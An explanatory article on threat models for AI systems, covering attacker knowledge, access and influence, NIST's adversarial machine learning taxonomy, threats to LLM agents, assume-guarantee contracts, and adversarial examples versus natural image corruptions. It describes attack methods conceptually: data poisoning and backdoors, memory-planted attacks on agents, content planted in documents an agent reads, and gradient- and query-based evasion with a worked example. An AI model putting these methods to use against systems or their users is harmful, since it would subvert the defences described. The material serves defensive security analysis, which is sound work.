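# Threat models for AI systems: actors, knowledge, access, and faults without an attacker

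## What a threat model states

A threat model is a written account of what could make a system violate a guarantee its owners have made about it. It lists the people, organisations and programs that can affect the system, and states what each of them knows, can reach and can change. It also lists faults that could occur without anyone intending them. Engineers have long written threat models for ciphers, bank networks and internet protocols, and now also write them for systems that learn from data. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who draft internet standards, describe a threat model as the capabilities designers assume an attacker has, namely information, computing power and control of the system. In their view, it identifies the threats that matter and explicitly excludes others, since a sufficiently dedicated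 attacker with enough resources can defeat nearly any system.

### The parts, shown on a spam filter

A mid-sized company might use a spam filter in which a statistical model scores each incoming message, and messages above a threshold go to the junk folder. Employees can press "report spam" or "not spam", and the filter retrains every week on a pool of examples that includes their labels.

An actor is any person, organisation or program that can affect the filter, whether hostile or not. Spammers are actors, and so are the employees, the mail administrator, the software vendor and newsletter publishers. An adversary is an actor whom the analyst assumes will try to break the promise. A careful analyst may treat the vendor as an adversary even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

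Influence means the inputs, data, code, parameters or hardware that an actor can change. A spammer controls the wording, links and sender names of their own messages. An employee can change the training examples through the report button, and the vendor can change the code and the model's parameters. Knowledge means what an actor knows about the system and its defences. One spammer may know only that some filter exists, another may know the product's name and guess what it looks for, and a third may have a complete copy of the filter. Access means the interfaces, accounts, files and machines that an actor can use, directly or through the system. Every spammer can deliver mail to the company's server, but one who also has a mailbox there can send it test messages and see which folder they land in.

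Constraints are the limits on an actor, including money, time, number of attempts and risk of detection. Some come from the actor's own purpose. A spammer selling pills, for example, could get a message past a filter by removing every reference to them, but the message would earn nothing. Capability is what the actor can do with its combined influence, knowledge, access, skill and resources.

The analyst also lists disturbances, which are departures from normal conditions that nobody chose in order to break the promise. For example, the server crashes, a delay holds up the weekly training, a memory fault flips a bit in one of the parameters, or the model misjudges an honest invoice. The analyst must also draw a trust boundary, which separates the components that designers assume will behave as specified from those for which they make no such assumption. The operating system usually goes inside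 the boundary and the text of incoming mail outside. The employees' reports are harder to place because they come from colleagues, but anyone who has stolen a colleague's password can send them too.

Rescorla and Korver describe security as a series of related and somewhat independent properties, and note that not every application needs all of them. Suppose the company's spam filter catches nearly all spam. A competitor of one of the company's suppliers then sends employees junk mail stuffed with the supplier's product names. Employees report it, the filter retrains, and from the next week on the supplier's real offers go to the junk folder. The filter still catches nearly all spam, but it no longer reliably delivers legitimate mail. A privacy officer may care about neither property, and want to know whether someone who obtains the trained filter could work out what the employees' emails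 contained.

The actor matters as much as the promise. A filter that stops spammers who guess at wordings may fail immediately against a spammer who has a copy of it and can test thousands of wordings overnight without sending a message. The claim "the filter is secure" is neither true nor false unless it comes with a promise and a list of actors and their limits. A testable claim would be "Honest mail arrives as long as outsiders control no more than one training example in a hundred."

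### Kerckhoffs, Dolev–Yao and STRIDE

Three older ideas supplied most of these parts. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key has to stay secret, and users must be able to change it easily. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the adversary knows everything except one small, replaceable secret, because soldiers can replace a key in minutes, while a new machine takes years. The principle fits learned systems less neatly. A spam filter has no key, so the only secret it could have is the model itself, which its operator cannot replace in minutes.

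A century later the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker on the network. According to a draft on attack terminology from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, this attacker can view messages in transit and selectively delete them. In the common textbook version, the attacker can also forge, alter and repeat messages but cannot break encryption without the key. Rescorla and Korver built the internet's threat model along similar lines. They assumed that the attacker controls the channel almost completely but has not compromised the computer at either end, because protecting a conversation when the attacker controls one end is, in their words, "extraordinarily difficult". They chose to draw the trust boundary around the end machines. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, an individual IETF draft that is not an agreed standard, later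 reviewed what their 2003 guide had put in and out of scope.

Choosing the wrong threat model can be expensive. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed failures in retail banking systems and concluded that their designers had prepared for the wrong opponent. They had defended against codebreakers, but most of the frauds came from errors in implementation and management.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 as a checklist for software developers. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts go through a diagram of the system and check each part for each type of threat. On the spam filter they would find forged senders, a doctored training pool, an employee who denies having released a dangerous message,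 leaked mail, a flooded server and a user who has acquired an administrator's rights. The checklist works well for finding kinds of harm, but the analyst still has to add who would do the harm, with what knowledge and on what budget.

### NIST's scheme for machine learning

The most widely usable vocabulary for learned systems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It has separate lists for predictive systems, which sort or score things, as spam filters do, and generative systems, which produce text or images.

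Attacks can occur at two stages, training and deployment. During training, an attacker may control part of the data, its labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm. Attacks that use this control are called poisoning. The competitor with the supplier's product names was carrying out a poisoning attack. Spam classification was among the first targets on which researchers demonstrated poisoning, in 2008. After deployment, an attacker can reword inputs so that the model misjudges them, which is called evasion, or query the model to learn about its training data or parameters.

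Vassilev and colleagues list three attacker goals for predictive systems. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system, an integrity violation makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the data or the model. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. In misuse, the attacker is often an ordinary user, and the people the restrictions protect may have no dealings with the system.

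The scheme has six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | On the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training examples | Get messages into the pool from which the filter retrains |
| Label limit | Supply examples without choosing their labels | Send junk that employees will mark, one way or the other |
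| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Alter the filter's weights in a vendor's update |
| Testing data control | Modify inputs to the finished model | Reword a message so that it scores low |
| Source code control | Modify the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses | Change the library that computes the scores |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the results | Send test messages to a mailbox and look where they land |

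"Label limit" is an odd entry in the list because it only restricts the attacker. It still describes the competitor's situation exactly, since the employees did the labelling. Some attacks require more than one capability on the list. For example, a backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes a poisoned model misbehave whenever an input contains it, and an attacker who plants one through the data needs to control some training examples and, later, the inputs.

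For generative systems the list shrinks to four: training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control means the attacker can alter documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. It resembles testing data control, except that the system fetches the input in response to someone else's innocent request instead of receiving it from the attacker.

A threat model states what the attacker knows about the system. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, including the architecture and training data. Black-box attacks assume little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks make very strong assumptions, but defend them as a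 way to test a system against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical, but this depends on the system. If a developer has published a model's parameters, an attacker can gain white-box knowledge by downloading them.

Their white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. It seems better to record this knowledge separately. A spammer can have every parameter of a filter without suspecting that there is a second filter behind it, and a defence tested only against such spammers will look better than it is.

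Vassilev and colleagues exclude two kinds of problem from the scheme. They leave attacks on the platform to the traditional taxonomies of computer security, even when the attacker gains model control, for example by stealing the administrator's password to edit the filter. They also leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, though whether these belong in a threat model is disputed.

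### Position and persistence

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Attacks on an agent span more places and more time than attacks on a filter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an adversary by knowledge and goal, much as NIST does, and by two further properties.

A threat model can state the adversary's position relative to the system. An external adversary has no access to the system but can put content where the agent will find it. A semi-trusted adversary, such as a malicious user, has legitimate but limited access. A supply-chain adversary works upstream on the models, tools or software frameworks later used to build the agent. Position matters because adversaries with the same capability can require different controls. An outsider who provokes reports, an employee who makes them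 and a vendor who supplies the initial examples can all gain control over the spam filter's training data, but vetting employees does nothing about the outsider or the vendor. Chu also lists six classes of actor and the trust each usually has. The developer has the most, followed by the operator, the user and the environment, which is whatever the agent reads. Other agents have the trust that goes with their role, and suppliers should have none. The classes do not form a simple ranking, because a malicious operator and a malicious supplier require different controls.

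The other property is persistence, meaning whether the adversary gets a single interaction or can keep up a campaign over many sessions. Chu connects it with the time between planting an attack and its effect. Both may happen within one call to the model or one session, or they may be weeks apart if the attacker plants something in the agent's long-term memory and a later session retrieves it. The delay may also not be limited by sessions, because the fault is in the model's parameters and stays inactive until triggered, or because behaviour drifts slowly without any single planted item. Attacks through memory are hard to notice because the planting looks like an ordinary write, the effect begins with an ordinary read, and no single session contains both.

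An attack on the spam filter can also unfold over months. A sender mails out harmless recipes for three months, employees mark them "not spam", and in the fourth month the same sender, in the same style, asks for bank details. A test that examines one week at a time will miss this attack. Among the 116 papers in the survey, Chu found no benchmark that tests an agent against attacks spread over several sessions or dormant in its parameters. One person classified all the papers, and the search left out most conference talks and vendors' reports, so the survey's exact counts deserve little weight. The absence of such benchmarks from these papers is a more reliable finding, because a single counterexample among them would refute it.

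### Influence, knowledge and access apart

A threat model should state the attacker's influence, knowledge and access separately, though people who draw up threat models tend to combine them under "what the attacker has". In network security, an attacker can have one without another. Rescorla and Korver describe an attacker who only reads traffic and collects passwords, and another who sends forged packets but never sees the replies. Their clearest example is replay, which requires influence but no knowledge of the message's content. Someone records an encrypted order for a purchase and sends it again, and the shop delivers twice even though the attacker cannot read the order.

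Around the spam filter one can find people who hold exactly one of the three:

- An engineer who left the vendor last year remembers what the filter looks for and where the threshold lies. Her accounts no longer work and she can change nothing. She has knowledge.
- An auditor has a read-only login to the junk folder. He can alter no message and no setting, and nobody has explained to him how the scoring works. He has access.
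- The author of a cookery blog has no mailbox at the company and has never heard of its filter. Employees like to forward her posts to each other and mark them "not spam", so every week she shifts what the filter takes for normal mail. She has influence, and she is not even hostile.

These cases need different remedies. Closing accounts works against people like the auditor but not against the blogger. Keeping the design secret might slow down a stranger, but the engineer who left already knows it. Limiting how much any one sender can change the training pool would restrain the blogger and any attacker in the same position.

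An actor can also turn one of the three into another over time. An auditor who reads the junk folder for a year will have a fair idea of what the filter blocks. Vassilev and colleagues likewise note that attackers often use model extraction, which reconstructs a model from its answers to queries, less to have the model than to make stronger attacks possible. A threat model should therefore record both what an actor has at the start and what the actor can acquire later.

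### The security contract

A security contract states what a system guarantees and the assumptions, including those about threats, under which it guarantees it. The form comes from system design, where engineers who build a large system from separately made components write an assume-guarantee contract for each one. The contract is a pair (A, G), in which A is what the component may assume about its environment and G is what it delivers whenever A holds. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G", and a valid environment satisfies A. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) requires the guarantee to hold when the component is connected to any compatible environment, not just a typical one. Some contracts are impossible for any component to fulfil. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying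 Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) calls a contract realisable if the system has a strategy that ensures G whenever the environment satisfies A.

An implication with a false premise is true, so when A fails, the component satisfies its contract no matter what it does. Suppose the filter's makers have proved that honest mail arrives as long as at most one report in a hundred is malicious. If a fraudster takes over fifty mailboxes and reports from all of them, the filter may block every invoice, and the proof will still be correct but will no longer apply. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, observe that nobody can settle assumptions about an environment before that environment is fixed, and they propose monitoring it at run time and raising an alarm when it departs from A. This helps a good deal with faults,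 but less with an adversary who knows the alarm's threshold and stays just below it.

Contracts can also be used to rank security claims. One component can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, a contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A′ implies A and "G or not A" implies "G′ or not A′". *Pacti* (2023), a tool for computing with contracts, uses the same kind of ordering. A filter whose guarantee holds with five malicious reports in a hundred can therefore replace one whose guarantee holds with only one. A proof against white-box adversaries also covers black-box adversaries with the same influence and limits, because an attacker with full knowledge can do anything an attacker without it can. Experimental results carry over less well, because a white-box attack may have failed only because the researchers searched badly.

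The meaning of "contract" varies in this literature. In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020), a contract specifies what a processor may expose to an observer, such as the memory addresses a program accesses. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) makes the condition explicit: if a program meets a stated constraint, the hardware must not leak the program's secrets. The assumption here is about the program, and the adversary is modeled only as an observer with a fixed view of the machine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the term to limits on what an AI agent may do. It distinguishes compliance on paper from actual safety, since a payment can be within budget in the agent's records even though the service charged extra without disclosing it.

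It is not settled what should go into A for AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that classical defences with proofs rest on precise assumptions, such as a core of software that the attacker cannot tamper with or a mathematical problem that nobody can solve fast enough. It concludes that the corresponding assumption for agents is unclear. One answer is to assume nothing about the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the software around it, which moves the trust boundary to the point where the model's output reaches that software. This position is attractive because it shortens A, but it also narrows G, since the surrounding software can enforce which files an agent opens or whom it pays but cannot in general enforce that the agent's advice is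 sound.

### The contract as a formula

Let S be the set of strategies that the threat model allows the adversary, and D the set of disturbances it lists. Write G(a, d) for "the guarantee holds when the adversary follows strategy a and disturbance d occurs". In its strict form the contract is:

*for every a in S and every d in D, G(a, d) holds.*

Assumption A is now that the adversary's strategy lies in S and the disturbance lies in D. A strategy is a complete plan for how the adversary will respond to everything they have observed so far. Influence determines what a plan can change, knowledge and access determine what it can depend on, and constraints rule out plans that cost too much, take too long or run too great a risk of detection.

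*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) has conditions of this strict kind, for a protocol in which two parties exchange signatures on a contract with the help of a trusted third party. The conditions involve no probabilities and must hold for all possible behaviours of the communication channels and for all fair schedulers, where a scheduler is whatever decides whose turn comes next. The result is that no coalition of participants can defeat another's objective while achieving its own. The last clause limits S, because it excludes a participant who is willing to lose as long as others lose too.

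Often nobody can meet the strict form. If D contains the simultaneous failure of every mail server, no filter delivers honest mail under every d, and a statistical model will misjudge some honest letter sooner or later without any help. The probabilistic form replaces "every d" by a bound on chance:

*max over a in S of Pr_d [ G(a, d) fails ] < p.*

The condition is that the probability of the guarantee failing, taken over random disturbances d, must stay below p even for the plan a that makes it largest. Work on contracts has included probability for some time, from *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) to *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), which deals with software-controlled machinery.

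The number p means little without a unit. If it bounds the risk of a single message, an adversary who can send n messages may have a total chance of success of up to n times p. Either G has to cover a whole period, such as a year of mail, or the constraints have to include the number of attempts.

### Why chance gets a probability and the adversary does not

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, asked why people kept finding errors in security protocols of only two to five messages, sometimes years after publication. Their explanation was the hostile opponent, who in effect acts as a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only from random errors and mistakes that engineers have well-tried methods for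 handling.

The formula treats Murphy (accidents) and Satan (attackers) differently because past frequency helps predict accidents but not attacks. Stray particles flip bits in memory at a rate unrelated to the harm the flips will do, so an engineer can count flips this year and expect about as many next year. Now suppose an odd phrase carries spam past the filter and appears in one honest message in a million. As an accident it is negligible, but a spammer who discovers the phrase will put it in every message from then on. It was rare only because honest senders had no reason to use it. Unlike bit flips, adversaries also respond to defences.

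Insurers and risk managers estimate the probability of an attack, which is sensible for deciding how much to spend on protection. A threat model covers what happens if somebody does attack, and the guarantees made under it should hold against attackers more ingenious than the average spammer.

"For every" can also apply to disturbances that nobody causes deliberately. When the distribution of a disturbance is unknown, as with delays on an overloaded network or crashes that tend to happen together, a designer does better to require the guarantee for every d within some bound, as the signature protocol does for its channels, because an invented probability would be worse than none. Whether an event belongs to a or d depends on what the adversary can do. Server crashes count as chance only while the adversary cannot cause them, and a spammer who can flood the server can cause them.

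It remains to settle who moves first. Suppose that the adversary has to choose a plan without seeing d. For each fixed plan there is some set of disturbances under which it succeeds. An adversary who sees d before acting can pick, for each d, whichever plan succeeds against it, so this adversary wins on every disturbance that would have favoured the fixed plan and perhaps on many others. The chance of failure becomes

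*Pr_d [ some a in S makes G fail ],*

which is never smaller than the earlier maximum and can be far larger. Imagine that two servers share the company's mail, that a fault stops one of them each night with equal chance, and that an adversary is able to stop one more. Guessing blindly, they take down the surviving server on half the nights; with a look at the public status page, on all of them. The same formula covers both adversaries, provided that S says whether plans may depend on d.

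Under the strict form the order makes no difference, because G holds for every pair of a and d, even if the adversary sees d before choosing a. A designer who offers only a probability must also state what the adversary can observe and when, including outage notices, error messages and the system's own randomness. If the company defends the filter by shifting its threshold at random every hour, the shift is part of d, and the defence helps only until a spammer finds the current threshold by sending a few test messages.

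## An image classifier: small chosen changes and ordinary noise

An image classifier is a model that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It can return a wrong label even when it works as built. Someone may alter a picture on purpose so that the model mislabels it, or fog, a shaking camera or ice on the lens may degrade the picture. Researchers test for these two problems separately, and a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other.

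### The ε limit

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) examines the then-recent discovery that neural networks mislabel some pictures that differ only slightly from pictures they label correctly. In one demonstration, the researchers changed each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person comparing the two pictures would not notice the difference, but GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave them different labels.

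Most later work on defences used one threat model. The adversary has white-box knowledge of the model and of any defence around it. They receive a picture and may change every pixel in it, but none by more than a fixed amount ε (the Greek letter epsilon). If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the limit is

*|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.*

The adversary wins if the model gives x′ a wrong label or, in a harder version, one particular wrong label. The largest single change is the ℓ∞ norm of the difference between the two pictures. Some researchers instead limit the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) or the straight-line distance between the pictures (ℓ2).

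*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that most papers also assume, often without stating it, that the adversary can write pixel values directly into the model's input. Someone who wants to fool a camera in the street can usually change only the scene in front of it.

The usual score is the share of test pictures for which some permitted change causes an error. In the notation of the security contract, this is *Pr_d [ some a in S makes G fail ]*, where d is the random draw of a picture and S contains every change within ε. This is the version in which the adversary sees d before acting.

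### Why a precise limit made defences testable

An adversary with no limits can defeat any classifier, for example by flipping bits in its parameters, or by pasting a dog over the cat in an image and counting the answer "dog" as an error. If the limits are vague, a defender can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a problem of falsifiability. It must be possible for an experiment to contradict a scientific claim, but without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

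A claim of robustness is easier to test when it gives a number for ε, the largest change allowed to an image. Suppose a team claims that its classifier stays 60 percent accurate under any change up to ε. If the team publishes the model, other people can search for harmful changes within that limit, and anyone can subtract the original image from the altered one to check that no pixel changed by more than ε. If ε is small enough, the original label still applies, so nobody has to judge whether the altered picture still shows a cat. If a defence claims to withstand changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count a larger change as a break, although it may reveal that the defence has little practical use.

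The search normally uses gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the model's error and how fast the error rises. An adversary who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient for all pixels at once and change each pixel in the direction that increases the error, as far as ε permits.

Few defences against these attacks have held up. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposals that later papers showed to be less robust than first reported. A typical cause is gradient masking, where the defence distorts the gradient so that standard attacks fail. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an adversary who knows about the defence can find them by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs or by using a different measure of error. Carlini and colleagues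 therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defence being tested, and see very limited value in tests that use attacks tuned against older defences. The same requirement applies equally to defences for language models.

Even a good test can only refute a claim of robustness, since an attack may fail because its search was poor. Computing the true worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. A published robustness score is therefore an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower. Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether a paper's white-box attack succeeds less often than its black-box attack. If it does, the researchers have not found the best white-box attack.

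The defender may still keep some secrets. Kerckhoffs required that a secret be easy to replace, and Carlini and colleagues add that nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws anew for each picture can meet both requirements, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

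### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the power of tiny changes with the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the sum, which is its score, with a threshold. Take a picture with 10,000 pixel values, and suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The adversary, who knows the weights, raises each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then moves the score by 0.01ε in the same direction, and together they move it by

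*10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε.*

Now replace the adversary with noise, which adds to each pixel an independent random amount spread evenly between −ε and ε. Such an amount has variance ε²/3. Weighting it multiplies the variance by 0.01², and the variances of the 10,000 pixels add up:

*variance = 10,000 × 0.0001 × ε²/3 = ε²/3, so the standard deviation is ε/√3 ≈ 0.58ε.*

About half the random changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, while the adversary's changes all push it the same way. Under the same limit, the adversary moves the score about 173 times as far as one standard deviation of the noise. With n weights of equal size, the ratio is √(3n), so it grows with the size of the picture. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is 672.

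Suppose a picture's score lies 50ε above the threshold. The adversary can push it below with changes slightly more than half as large as the limit permits. To do the same, noise would have to land about 87 standard deviations from its average, which nobody will ever observe in a test. Carlini and colleagues give a less extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it fail. An adversary who finds that failure may be able to repeat it at will, like the spammer with the odd phrase.

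Experiments on a real network support this. Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and set ε to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary training, a network mislabelled 89.4 percent of the attacked digits. Training with noise made little difference. The error rate on attacked digits was 86.2 percent when the noise was plus or minus ε, chosen at random for each pixel, and 90.4 percent when it was drawn uniformly from the permitted range. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from freshly attacked digits, reduced the rate to 17.9 percent. That figure probably overstates the method's protection, because training and testing used the same quick one-step attack. This attack is weak, but the noise-trained networks still failed against it.

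The arithmetic is exact for a linear model, but researchers dispute whether it explains why deep networks are vulnerable. The explanation depends on a network being almost linear near any one picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the step from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces, and that attack directions cross more of them than random directions do. The MNIST experiment shows a large gap between chosen and random changes, whichever explanation is right.

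### Fog, blur and rotation

A classifier protected against an adversary may still fail on ordinary accidents, because most of them change a picture by more than the adversary's limit allows. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will, but that follows only for randomness within the limit. Fog can turn a black pixel grey, a change a hundred times the smallest step in an image file. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel, which a viewer would barely notice, is a large change in any ℓp norm for most pictures, because every edge moves. Blur and rotation also cause large changes at edges.

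Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test for accidents. It uses the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to them, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions. The kinds fall into noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and most have an everyday cause: poor light, a lens out of focus, frost on the glass, heavy file compression, even bit errors. The quantity they want to measure is

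*E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],*

the probability that the classifier f gives the corrupted picture c(x) its correct label y, averaged over corruptions c roughly as often as they occur in the world. The formula has no adversary in it, only disturbances.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so for each kind Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five severities and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also made far fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet in how much accuracy the networks lost through corruption.

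Rotation is in ImageNet-P, a companion test to ImageNet-C, and not in ImageNet-C itself. ImageNet-P shows a network a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames and counts how often the network's label changes from one frame to the next. Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, made labels much steadier in these tests, although attackers had already bypassed it under the threat model it was designed for.

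ImageNet-C has its own threat model, which is also open to criticism. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because they want to measure how a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who object that this underestimates robustness in many applications, since the tested model has no prior knowledge of a corruption even if it encounters the same one repeatedly. A camera on a foggy road, for example, records fog for hours, and its software could adapt.

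Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, directly measured how adversarial training affects robustness to corruptions. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to much smaller pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled correctly, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
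|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 87 |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 68 | 83 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57 | 80 |
| Brightness | 95 | 87 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy across all corruptions from 77 to 81 percent, but it worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. The mean corruption error divides a network's errors on each corruption by the ordinary network's errors, so it gives great weight to fog and brightness, where the ordinary network made few mistakes and the adversarially trained one made more than twice as many. On this evidence, whether adversarial training helps with corruptions depends on which corruptions the owner expects and how the owner weights them.

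Yin and colleagues explain these results in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of broad, smooth patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Adversarial training made the network rely more on the broad patterns, which helps when grain or blur damages the detail but hurts when fog or low contrast disturbs the broad patterns. The explanation works well for high frequencies but less well for low ones. When they trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations and involves no adversary, did best, with 86 percent average accuracy and a corruption error of 64.

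These results describe networks that researchers built between 2012 and 2019, mostly on small or medium-sized collections of pictures, so they are a poor basis for estimating how a 2026 model performs in fog. The threat model is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tests the vision of much newer systems and still looks for the smallest change, measured by a norm, that alters the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that machine-learning systems remain open to attacks that cause spectacular failures, including stop signs misread as speed limit signs.

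### Who would attack a classifier this way?

Critics also favour the stop sign as an example. Gilmer and colleagues ask what someone who wanted self-driving cars to miss a stop sign would do. Computing a subtle pattern of stickers takes skill, and the pattern may not work on the car's software. Knocking the sign over is more reliable and takes no technical knowledge. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

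Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives a random picture and must return one that nobody can tell from it. Under looser rules, the attacker must preserve what the picture shows, produce something that looks unsuspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement. The loosest rule allows any submission. There are plausible attackers for the looser rules, and in several cases real ones. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers accept the altered picture. Spammers draw their image advertisements from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example for the strictest rule, which is the closest to the ε limit.

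They also showed that robustness within the limit may have little to do with robustness under looser rules. The best defence on MNIST at the time had withstood every published attack within its ε of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed only the background pixels, by any amount. Drawing a random line across the digit, with no knowledge of the model, produced an error after a median of six attempts.

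An even simpler attack is to submit unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that many defences make it easier by increasing errors on unmodified pictures. In figures from Yin and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error rate on such pictures from about 4 to about 13 percent, so an attacker would need about eight pictures on average instead of 27.

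Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagrees with this part of it. He thinks security depends on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat errors, and that the overall share of inputs that cause errors is mostly irrelevant. The fast gradient attack produces images from a set with zero volume, yet it causes an error almost every time on an undefended model. The linear example supports him, because the noise would never produce the change that the adversary computes in one step.

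Researchers also dispute the assumption that attackers have full knowledge of the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make this case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and their evidence includes entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders have no access to such a detector's gradients and that operators do not design these systems for outsiders to query. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue, and found that in some cases academics had carried them out without malice and it was unclear who else would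 want to. The lack of documented cases does not prove that attackers never use gradients, and a defender who finds an evasive file may not be able to tell whether its author used gradients or trial and error. Still, researchers have looked, and the attackers they have documented mostly use simpler methods.

An attacker without gradients may achieve the same result more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack, trying random variations and keeping the best. In the linear example, someone who can submit pictures and read the exact score could nudge one pixel at a time, learn the sign of every weight in about 10,000 queries, and then make the full change of 100ε. With 100 queries, the same method yields a change of only 1ε. Cleverer methods need fewer queries. Success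 rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries are common in the literature, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that these methods work less well against commercial image services.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry between April and July 2023, 201 of whom answered every question. The model was closed to outsiders for 75.5 percent of respondents and public for 7.7 percent. Only 4.1 percent reported that outsiders had both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. 34.6 percent reported that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

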